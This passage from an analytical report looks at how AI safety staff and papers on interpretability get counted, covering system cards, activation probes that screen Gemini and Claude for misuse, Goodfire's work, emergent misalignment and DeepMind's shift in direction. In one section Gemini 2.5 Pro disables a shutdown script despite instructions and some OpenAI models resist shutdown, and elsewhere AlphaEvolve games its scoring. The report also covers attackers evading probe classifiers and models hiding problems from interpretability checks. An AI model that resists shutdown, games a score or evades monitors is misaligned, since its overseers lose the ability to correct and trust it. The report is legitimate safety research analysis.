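| By team | 20 | 20% |
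| All as evaluation | 16 | 16% |
| All as interpretability | 22 | 22% |
| Half as each | 19 | 19% |

The half in the last row is an assumption. A company could replace it with the fraction of staff time spent studying internals rather than designing scenarios and scoring behaviour. Splitting the hours is the best way to calculate a share, because each hour counts once and the categories add up to 100%. The 22% figure is better for someone who wants to know how much safety work uses interpretability at all, but adding it to an evaluation figure that includes the same hours would count them twice. Outsiders don't have the records to choose a precise split, so they should report the range from 16% to 22%.

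### What system cards reveal and leave out

System cards show that Anthropic uses interpretability on its commercial models before release and on problems that arise in training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it had sometimes fixed training problems exposed by monitoring SAE features. It didn't use the features directly as a reward in training. By contrast, papers on new methods often focus on showing that a method works, and can leave readers unsure whether anyone at the company relies on it.

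The cards also contain disappointing results of a kind that often goes unpublished, including two from the work on Mythos Preview that would be unlikely to become papers of their own. The researchers tried to explain changes in the model's behaviour during training by changes in particular features, and largely failed. A simple search of the training data for key phrases was sometimes more informative. They also built a probe for test awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly related to the activation verbalizer's results.

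But the cards can leave out what an investigation eventually found. The February card showed that Opus 4.6 represented Russian long before replying in it, but the NLA paper gave the likely cause, which was that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The NLA's descriptions had led the researchers to look for such data.

The cards also give little idea of how much work lay behind the examples. Anthropic described three training episodes from the monitoring of Mythos Preview as a few of many but did not give the number that staff reviewed. Readers have to infer the scale of some tools from incidental details. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, for example, one SAE feature is numbered 1,016,802, which suggests the SAE had more than a million features.

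Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on Mythos Preview, discloses that the company removed passages from the public version because they could help people misuse AI or reveal commercially sensitive information. It also describes the interpretability work on recent models as "limited", but doesn't say how much staff time or computing the work took, or how many cases it covered.

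## Activation probes deployed in Gemini

Anthropic audits its models mostly before release, while Google also uses interpretability tools after release. Activation probes check for requests for help with cyberattacks while people use Gemini. Findings by Kramár and colleagues helped Google deploy these probes. The probes are harder to classify than audits because they are now part of a commercial product.

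### How a probe scores a prompt

The probe reads Gemini's activations at one middle layer, where each token of the prompt has its own list of activations. It scores each token, combines the scores into one, and compares that score with a threshold.

The simplest version is the linear probe, for which Kramár and colleagues give the formula

*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ).

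*S* is the prompt, *n* is its number of tokens, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens' lists of activations. *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation in a token's list. To calculate *w*·*x*₁, the probe multiplies each of the first token's activations by its weight and adds up the results. It does the same for every other token, then divides the total by *n* to get the average. Finally, it adds a constant and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. The probe was trained on only about 3,200 examples, none of them long.

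Averaging fails on long prompts because harmless text lowers the average. For example, suppose 100 tokens ask for help with an attack and score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. If the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses it. The highest score is 10 in both prompts, so a probe that used the maximum would catch both.

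But a maximum can depend on a single token that scores high by accident, which is more likely in a long prompt. One design based on the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long test prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reduced this problem with a running average. At each token, the probe adds half of the token's score to half of the previous average, and the final score is the highest value the average reaches.

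Kramár and colleagues tested that method and developed several of their own. The one they selected passes each token's activations through a small neural network, then calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. The probe learns during training which tokens should get the most weight. An accidental high score has less effect on an average of ten tokens than on a maximum over single tokens, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the highest average.

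| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The researchers also tried training a probe with a related design directly on long prompts. Its overall error was slightly lower, at 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much.

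### Cost, accuracy and determined attackers

For the last row of the table, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a complete language model, to pick out the attacks from the prompts. The selected probe was about as accurate and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Whether the probe or Flash does better overall depends on how the researchers weight different mistakes. In the table, a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack. In an earlier version of the analysis it counted fifty times as much, and the selected probe had an error of 0.9% to Flash's 1.3%. They lowered the weight because the earlier one led to classifiers that missed too many attacks.

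A combined system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends anything in between to Flash. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix to the paper gives about 3%. It made fewer mistakes than the probe or Flash alone, but the margins of error are wide.

Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and language-model classifiers also had trouble with such attacks. The probes can catch many harmful requests using little compute, but Google still needs other safeguards.

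An outsider could easily overlook interpretability researchers' role in this safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Its cybersecurity chapter says the company will continue to deploy "mitigations" but doesn't describe them.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models rather than probes to check prompts and answers for help with dangerous weapons. This added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

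Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested alternatives that needed less computing on requests about biological weapons. A probe with a running average did better than a separate classifier that needed 2% as much computing as the model it protected, but worse than one that needed 9%. When the probe screened prompts first and passed only suspicious ones to a large classifier, the computing required fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. These computing figures are illustrative because Anthropic withheld the real ones for commercial reasons. The researchers had not yet tested the probes against people trying to defeat them.

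*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came out of this work and protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe reads activations from every layer, while Google DeepMind's reads only one. It also checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, whereas Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a language-model classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of requests. People hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

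The new system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as a single language-model classifier that checks everything. Probes account for only part of the reduction. Before adding them, the researchers had cut computing by a factor of 5.4 by using newer models, more efficient software and a small language model to screen the traffic. Replacing that small model with a probe cut the remaining computing by a factor of about eight.

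### Four ways to count the same probes

The authorship of Google DeepMind's paper is a good reason to count it as interpretability. Its seven authors include Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team and described the team's recent work in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and Arthur Conmy, who told Delaney and colleagues that they had missed about half of the team's output. Nanda, Conmy and a third author, Bilal Chughtai, also helped write Sharkey and colleagues' review of mechanistic interpretability.

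"Interpretability" is one of the paper's keywords, but the word doesn't appear in the title or abstract. Someone who classified papers by title and abstract, as Delaney and colleagues did, would probably put this one in another category, because its abstract is about preventing misuse.

The researchers wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, even if it missed more attacks. This also shows that they were building part of a product, because someone who only wanted to learn what Gemini's activations represent would have had no reason to make that tradeoff.

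To see how much the choice matters, suppose a company has 100 FTEs in safety, 20 of them on its interpretability team. Three of the 20 develop probes. Two people on a misuse team collect data for the probes and test them. Five product engineers outside the safety organisation build the probes into the product and maintain them.

| Basis of the count | Treatment of the probe work | Interpretability FTEs | All safety FTEs | Share |
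|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | All ten people do interpretability | 27 | 105 | 26% |
| Purpose | All ten people do misuse prevention | 17 | 105 | 16% |
| Team | Everyone counts under their own team | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Budget line | The product budget pays for all ten people | 17 | 95 | 18% |

The method count is useful for judging how widely a company uses interpretability, if probing is interpretability, which researchers dispute. The purpose count is better for comparing effort on preventing misuse with effort on other kinds of safety. The team count is the easiest for outsiders to approximate, but it depends on how a company divides its staff into teams and what it names them. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they don't particularly care what their team is called.

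The budget line is the hardest to guess. If the company paid the three researchers and the two people on the misuse team from its safety budget, and only the five engineers from its product budget, the share would be 20%, the same as in the team count. A company could also move the cost of the probes from one budget to the other at launch. Interpretability's share would then fall from 20% to 18%, even though everyone was doing the same work.

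An analyst who counted one company's work by method and another's by purpose could find a gap of almost ten percentage points between two companies that do identical work. The companies' labels make this mistake easy. Google DeepMind's paper has interpretability as a keyword. Anthropic filed its summary of the 2026 system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, under "Alignment", although the summary describes probes as "a technique that builds on our interpretability research". Anthropic's 2025 study appeared on the alignment team's separate blog, which the 2026 count of company publications missed.

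Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude, compared with 23.7% for the original. If a company counts the computing cost of its safeguards as safety spending, the share of its spending that counts as safety will fall when it replaces expensive classifiers with probes, even if the new safeguards work better.

### The labour that counts miss

Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name from Google's Gemini Introspection group for adding probes to Gemini. None of the 15 is an author of the paper. The acknowledgements also name four people who contributed data and evaluations and five who built engineering tools.

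Anthropic listed more of these people as authors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, of whom 12 are credited only with infrastructure work and three were core developers of the probe. Staff estimates based on the two author lists would suggest that Anthropic put about four times as many people on this work as Google. Adding the 15 people from Gemini Introspection to Google DeepMind's seven authors gives 22, which removes most of the difference. Neither paper reports how much time anyone spent.

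Some of the hidden work is preparing the data. Requests for help with an attack can look much like questions from people who defend computer systems, so Google DeepMind needed cybersecurity experts to choose and label examples of both. A count by team would put those experts under security or leave them out.

Other people have to store and move the activations. Google DeepMind saves them to disk so that researchers can try new probe designs without running Gemini again. Anthropic's researchers instead recommend generating them during training, because saving activations from every layer would take far more space. Google DeepMind also had to write special software for its experiments with long prompts, because the activations didn't fit in its chips' memory. The software made the chips about five times as productive, but this is reported only in an appendix.

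AI did some of the design work. The researchers gave a basic probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. In one run it produced and tested about 2,500 designs, and the best was about as accurate as the probe the researchers selected. A headcount for this work would include only Joshua Engels, who ran AlphaEvolve. People still had a lot to do, because AlphaEvolve sometimes found ways to score well without solving the problem. When the researchers used it to write attacks on their own defences, it produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring treated a missing answer as a success.

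Probes need maintenance after they are deployed. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a new version of Gemini or Claude will usually need a retrained probe and another round of tests. Probes also need updating as misuse changes. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks, then extended its probes to cover warning signs it had found. According to Cyber Security News, the company also developed six new cybersecurity probes for the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

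This upkeep can take more work than the original research. If a probe takes three person-years to develop and two people then maintain it for four years, maintenance accounts for eight of the 11 person-years, or 73%. A count of papers would record one paper for the original research and nothing for the maintenance. If product engineers do the maintenance, a headcount of the interpretability team would miss it too, and so might a count of job advertisements that mention interpretability.

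## Interpretability used to improve models and sell services

A probe that blocks requests for cyberattacks is part of a product, but its purpose is to prevent harm. Other interpretability work helps with safety but also makes models cheaper to build, more accurate or easier to sell. An analyst could count an hour of this work as safety research or as product development, and people disagree about which is right.

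### What Hyena took from interpretability

Delaney and colleagues expect interpretability to help companies design more useful models, and they cite one example, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). *Hyena Hierarchy* presents a replacement for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Hyena instead combines earlier tokens using long filters, which a small network generates, and multiplies the results by other values calculated from the text. The computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

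Poli and colleagues compared model designs on small test tasks taken from interpretability research. Researchers had used these tasks to study how transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, pick up patterns from the text they are given. In one task, the model reads "a, 1, b, e, 3, f, b" and should answer "e", because e came after b earlier. Poli and colleagues made the tasks harder with longer sequences and more symbols. They also cited interpretability research as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity when processing language, so a method that needs less computation might work as well.

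A small Hyena model got 97.2% of the answers right on sequences of 131,000 tokens, and no other design that fitted in memory got more than 2.3%. Poli and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. With 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a standard transformer of the same size using about 18% less computation, but it saved less than 1% when they compared smaller models.

The savings in computation came from removing attention's pairwise comparisons, which engineers already knew were computationally demanding. Interpretability contributed tasks that made it possible to choose between designs using little computation, because designs that did better on them also tended to do better on ordinary text. But Poli and colleagues didn't study the inside of a trained model and use what they found to build a better one. Their paper is good evidence that interpretability can give designers ideas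 and tests, but weak evidence that engineers can learn how to improve a particular model by understanding it.

A count of company papers would leave out *Hyena Hierarchy*, which came from Stanford and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It would include the interpretability papers that *Hyena Hierarchy* drew on, at least two of which came from Anthropic. An analyst who classified research by its effects would have to reconsider those two papers because of what people at Stanford later did with them. Suppose a company had published 100 safety papers, 20 of them on interpretability, and the analyst removed two of those 20 for this reason. Interpretability's share would fall from 20% to 18%, years after the company had done the work.

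### Tracing bad behaviour to its cause

Debugging has a more direct effect on models. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, and find that its behaviour has changed unexpectedly. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

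In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of the misalignment. They trained an SAE on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They then ran the SAE on GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. Finally, they steered the model with the top-ranked features to see which ones affected its behaviour.

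One of these became known as the "toxic persona" feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any fine-tuning. Interpretability helped explain the misalignment, but the researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

OpenAI has published two follow-ups. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the other end of the list, the features that had fallen most, which included several associated with a helpful assistant. The SAE had about two million features, so ranking them saved the researchers a lot of searching. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

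The toxic persona may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to represent many distinct characters. The paper compares versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open Qwen models trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. If this explanation is right, turning down one feature might hide some of the damage without repairing it.

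Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have used a similar idea to prevent such changes. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. They had a language model write instructions that encouraged each trait and others that discouraged it. The difference between the tested model's average activations under the two sets of instructions gave the vector for that trait. The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors, the more of that trait it usually showed, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

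Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but could also make the model less capable. Chen, Arditi and colleagues therefore tried adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards, so that training would shift the model's weights less in that direction. This limited the unwanted change and did less damage to the model's general abilities. The vectors could also flag training examples likely to cause unwanted changes.

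It would be hard to say how much of this work is for safety. A model that flatters its users is dangerous for some of them, and it is also a worse product for the rest. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, cites a sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released after its expert testers had said the model felt "off". Goodfire argues that better debugging tools might have helped OpenAI follow up on that impression and find the cause. The engineers would have done the same work whether they were worried about users' mental health or about losing customers.

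The credits also leave the work's category unclear. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's post appeared on OpenAI's alignment blog, and according to its byline they worked "in collaboration with the Interpretability team". The post would count as interpretability if classified by method and as alignment if classified by blog. Neither approach would record it as product work, even if OpenAI's product engineers now use the method.

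### Goodfire's research and customers

Goodfire has an explicit commercial purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and it says its goal is to make AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software". McAleese counted all 29 of its full-time-equivalent staff as safety researchers working on interpretability.

Goodfire raised $50 million in a funding round that included Anthropic, as reported in Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). These sums don't measure safety spending, because a start-up also pays for salespeople and product engineers and may spend the money over several years.

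Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains how the company wants to use interpretability during training. In its example, a model trained in the ordinary way on mathematical solutions written in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the pirate speech. Goodfire used an SAE to break the planned change to the model into features, some for mathematics and some for pirate speech. The company wants developers to be able to keep the mathematical changes and reject the others. It expects the same approach to make training more efficient, by letting models learn more from each piece of human feedback, and to help align them, which would be safety work.

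In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on hallucinations, using the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They had it answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used its verdicts to train one probe that finds claims in Gemma's activations and another that estimates whether each claim is false.

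When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores become rewards in further training. Using the probes costs about one-ninetieth as much per judgement as having Gemini check the result. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

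The trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original, but only when the probes were attached and the best of 32 attempted corrections was chosen each time. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model hallucinated less to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improved what followed | 35 |
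| Corrections fixed the flagged claims themselves | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Only the first part would remain if someone used the trained model without the probes. Attaching the probes to the original, untrained model and inserting its corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so a large part of the benefit came from monitoring rather than training. The result is useful for anyone who wants a more reliable chatbot, but much of it might not count as safety under Delaney and colleagues' definition, which covers only large-scale misuse and accidents.

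The probes also show how quickly a technique can change purpose. Prasad and colleagues based their designs partly on Kramár and colleagues' work for Gemini. Classifying all probe research as misuse prevention would fit Gemini's probes but not Goodfire's.

Goodfire does some interpretability work that has little to do with AI safety under any definition. It has used interpretability to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease and hopes to extract new knowledge from other scientific models. If all 29 of Goodfire's FTEs worked on science or commercial products, removing them from McAleese's data would lower interpretability's share of safety staff from 20% to 16%. If half of their time went to safety, the share would be 18%. Goodfire hasn't published the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

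In November 2026 Goodfire's work became harder to assign to one company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training for debugging and alignment. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A count of OpenAI's staff would leave out Goodfire's researchers, and a count of papers would probably miss most of their work.

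OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A Chinese summary of that article, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says the companies reached no deal because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its services to several AI developers. An acquisition would have raised the number of OpenAI safety staff in McAleese's data from 15 to 44, even if nobody had started a new project.

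### Whether dual-use work counts as safety

People who count this work as safety usually cite its purpose or its effect on risk. Verdict reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified investing in Goodfire by calling interpretability one of the best ways to make neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire says that other companies seem to be racing towards superintelligence, so it wants to speed up alignment methods that could keep pace.

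Stated purposes are easy to record but hard to rely on, because a company that sells to AI developers has commercial reasons to describe its products as safety tools, even if its founders are sincere. The effects of the work matter more, but they are uncertain and may take years to appear.

The opposing view is that interpretability can do more to speed up the development of powerful AI than to improve safety. On this view, a better understanding of how models work will help companies build stronger ones, whether or not it also helps anyone control them. If stronger models arrive sooner, researchers have less time to solve the remaining safety problems, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit of the research. The argument is strongest for findings that make training cheaper and weakest for tools that only detect dangerous behaviour.

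Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) concluded in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that no single answer fits all interpretability research, because projects differ in how much they help alignment and how easily others can use them to advance capabilities. They recommended publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and showing it first to a few trusted people if it has more. In the same month Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed support for interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep it private if it began to offer large gains in capabilities.

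One reply is that secrecy prevents safety researchers at universities from building on a result, while the few companies that have seen it are the ones best able to use it to make stronger models. *Hyena Hierarchy* gives some support to both sides. It shows that published interpretability research can reach people who design more efficient models, but that research contributed only modestly to the paper's design, which also drew on many other ideas.

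If companies followed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, dual-use work would be especially hard to see. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects, including 20 on interpretability, and withholds five of the interpretability projects because they could advance capabilities. If it publishes everything else, interpretability will appear to be 16% of its safety work (15 of 95) instead of 20%. An outsider would also conclude that none of its interpretability work could do much to advance capabilities, although a quarter of it could.

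A separate objection is to training on a model's internals, regardless of the effect on capabilities. Researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on whether a model is safe. If developers also train the model to score well on their interpretability tools, it may learn to hide problems from them, making the check less reliable. Some critics therefore prefer the slower process of training a model, testing it and trying again, because it doesn't train the internals to pass the check.

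Goodfire accepts that this tension is real. It mainly suggests using one set of tools in training and a different set for the final test. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a test before release could use slower and more thorough ones. The company also reports that its hallucination probes still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training. This is encouraging, but a model gains less by hiding a wrong date than by hiding an intention to deceive its developers. Goodfire says its proposed solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before use on the most advanced models. It also says many interpretability tools share the same assumptions, so a model that evaded one might evade others.

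The disagreement is about whether the work does good, but an interpretability share measures effort. A project that speeds up capabilities still takes up people's time, and a funder who wants to know what companies are working on needs to see it. It is better to count dual-use work separately, so that readers who think it harmful can subtract it.

Anyone who subtracts it should apply the same test to other safety research. Delaney and colleagues found possible commercial benefits in several of their categories. Robustness could let companies sell AI for riskier uses such as surgery, and safety evaluations often involve making a model better at the task being tested. Human feedback has probably had the largest commercial effect. Interpretability's share therefore depends on which categories are removed. As the count of papers showed, it rises greatly when only human feedback is removed.

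### Ten people who do both kinds of work

The same problem arises with staff. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in 2024 that the borders between the company's teams were "porous in the best ways", and that it worked especially closely with the alignment team. Its members also often switched between research and engineering, so you can't tell from someone's team how they spend their time.

An imaginary company has an interpretability team of ten. Two people work only on safety. Five spend 60% of their time on safety and 40% on making products more reliable. Two spend 20% on safety and 80% on products, and one works only on products. The company also has 40 people who do other kinds of safety work full-time.

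| Rule for people who do both | Interpretability staff counted as safety | Share of all safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for any safety work | 9 | 18% |
| No credit unless all their work is safety | 2 | 5% |
| Full credit if safety is their main purpose | 7 | 15% |
| Credit for the share of time spent on safety | 5.4 | 12% |

The first rule counts everyone who contributes to safety, but it counts one day a week the same as a full-time job. The second helps find researchers whom commercial work can't distract, but it leaves out most of the team's safety work. The third, counting by main purpose, can exaggerate small changes. If the five people in the middle each cut their safety work from 60% to 45% of their time, a drop of six hours in a 40-hour week, the third rule's count falls from seven people to two, while the time-based figure falls only from 5.4 to 4.65.

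The time-based count follows the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, in which someone who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3 full-time equivalents (FTE) and a full-time researcher who works for six months counts as 0.5. Nobody can count as more than one FTE, however long their hours. The manual includes technicians and other staff who directly support research, so the engineers who build a team's tools would count.

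Visiting researchers can also count where they do the work. The manual includes outside contributors who are fully integrated into an organisation's research, but counts them separately from its employees. Apollo Research, another of the groups assessing OpenAI's models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they work full-time, they will add two FTEs to OpenAI's safety work for the year. If Goodfire sent a team of the same size for the same period, those two FTEs should count at OpenAI or Goodfire, but not both.

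Spending can also be counted twice. Suppose OpenAI paid Goodfire $5 million and Goodfire spent it all on researchers' salaries. Adding the two companies' spending would give $10 million for $5 million of research. The Frascati approach avoids this by recording spending at the organisation that does the research and totalling payments to other organisations separately.

Outsiders can't apply these rules, because team pages and LinkedIn profiles don't show how much time each person spends on customer work, such as fixing hallucinations. An outsider who knew only that some people on the imaginary team did both kinds of work would have to report a range from 5% to 18%.

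A company could narrow that range without publishing anyone's time sheets. Statistical offices have long had trouble measuring research at universities because researchers there also teach. They survey how a sample of staff spend their time, then apply the resulting percentages to everyone in similar jobs. The imaginary company could do the same and report that its interpretability team spends 54% of its time on safety. Anyone who knew the team had ten members could then calculate the 5.4 FTEs.

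Even with exact time records, the classification of some hours would be disputable. Suppose two of the 5.4 FTEs work on a probe that reduces hallucinations. The staff record this as safety work, but the company also advertises the probe to customers. Interpretability is 12% of safety work if the two FTEs count as safety and 8% if they count as product development. The manual's definitions don't settle which figure to use, because they separate research from other activities but don't distinguish safety from capabilities. The company would have to report the two FTEs separately.

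## Google DeepMind's change of direction and the limits of the term

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed direction over the previous year. The team used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It now looks for problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and suit its researchers' skills, and it uses whatever method works, even if that means never looking inside the model. A count of the team's staff would not have shown this change.

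### Why SAEs became a lower priority

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how few features they needed. The designs scored better on these measures over time, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. No SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

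The researchers learned more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on SAE features would work better than other probes on data unlike its training data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows anything about the person or thing in a question. Nanda said in a talk that SAEs help when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already have a concept in mind. The team still thought SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

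The Google DeepMind team also had broader reasons to doubt that anyone would soon reverse-engineer a leading model. When researchers switch off one part of a network to find out what it does, other parts often compensate and hide the effect. Models also now write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools before they answer, whereas most interpretability methods explain how a model picks a single word. The team doesn't rule out that reverse engineering could succeed with more time and money, but regards it as one of several approaches that might work.

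### What the team does instead

Projects now need a proxy task, a test on today's models that shows whether researchers are getting closer to a goal for future ones. They try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

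They stopped there, without examining any activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

The team lists the research it favours in a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025). One method on the list measures how much a single sentence in a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times, then repeat this with the cut just after the sentence. If 40 of the first hundred answers are right and 75 of the second, the sentence raised the chance of a right answer by 35 percentage points. The method explains something about the model's behaviour, again without using activations.

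Other items on the list do involve model internals. The team wants better probes for deception and sabotage, and is interested in using internals to influence training. For example, researchers can fine-tune a model while removing the directions in its activations that represent an unwanted concept, so that the model learns to do its task without that concept.

The DeepMind team's main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team of five steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing that it was being tested. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not an SAE. The DeepMind team called this a project "best done by mech interp researchers, despite not being mech interp". The size of Lindsey's team is one of the few staff figures available for this kind of work, but it doesn't show how much of their time the audit took.

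### The same team name with different work

The Google DeepMind team asked whether its new approach was really mechanistic interpretability and answered, "We would say no, it is not." It called the approach broader. Researchers don't need to settle what to call it, but an analyst calculating interpretability's share of a company's work has to decide whether to count it.

An appendix to the statement defines work as "mechanistic" if it concerns a model's internals, and as "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability meets both criteria. The team calls explanation that doesn't use internals, such as reading a model's written reasoning, "black-box interpretability". It calls work that reads or changes activations for some other purpose "model internals", and gives probes for misuse and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as examples. Work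 that meets neither criterion is standard machine learning. The team used to do only mechanistic interpretability, but now accepts work that meets either criterion.

An imaginary company with 50 people in safety, including a mechanistic interpretability team of ten, shows how this affects a count. At first, seven of the ten do reverse engineering and three use probes and steering to explain the model's behaviour. After a change of direction, two do reverse engineering, four use probes and steering for monitoring and control, and four explain the model's behaviour from its written reasoning and answers.

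| What the analyst counts | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the team | 20% | 20% |
| Reverse engineering | 14% | 4% |
| Work that uses internals to explain behaviour | 20% | 4% |
| Any work with internals | 20% | 12% |
| Work that uses internals or explains behaviour | 20% | 20% |

Counting by team name shows no change, while counting by content shows a fall whose size depends on the definition. The last row stays at 20% because the definition has widened along with the team's work. That figure would be higher in both periods if people on other teams also explained behaviour or worked with model internals, which is likely under such a broad definition. DeepMind hasn't published how its researchers divide their time, so outsiders can't calculate the real fall.

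A count by name can also rise for reasons that have little to do with explaining models. In a recruitment post, Google DeepMind advertised jobs in a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, which would use techniques based on model internals to make models safer in production. Under the definition in the appendix, much of that work would be "model internals" and not interpretability, but an analyst who counts teams with "interpretability" in their names would include everyone on the subteam.

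The date of the change is uncertain too. The team described a shift over the previous year, so an analyst who dated it to the announcement could be up to a year late. An analyst can't determine the date from publication dates either, because a paper on SAEs might come out months after its authors have moved on to something else.

### Whether the team has given up on understanding

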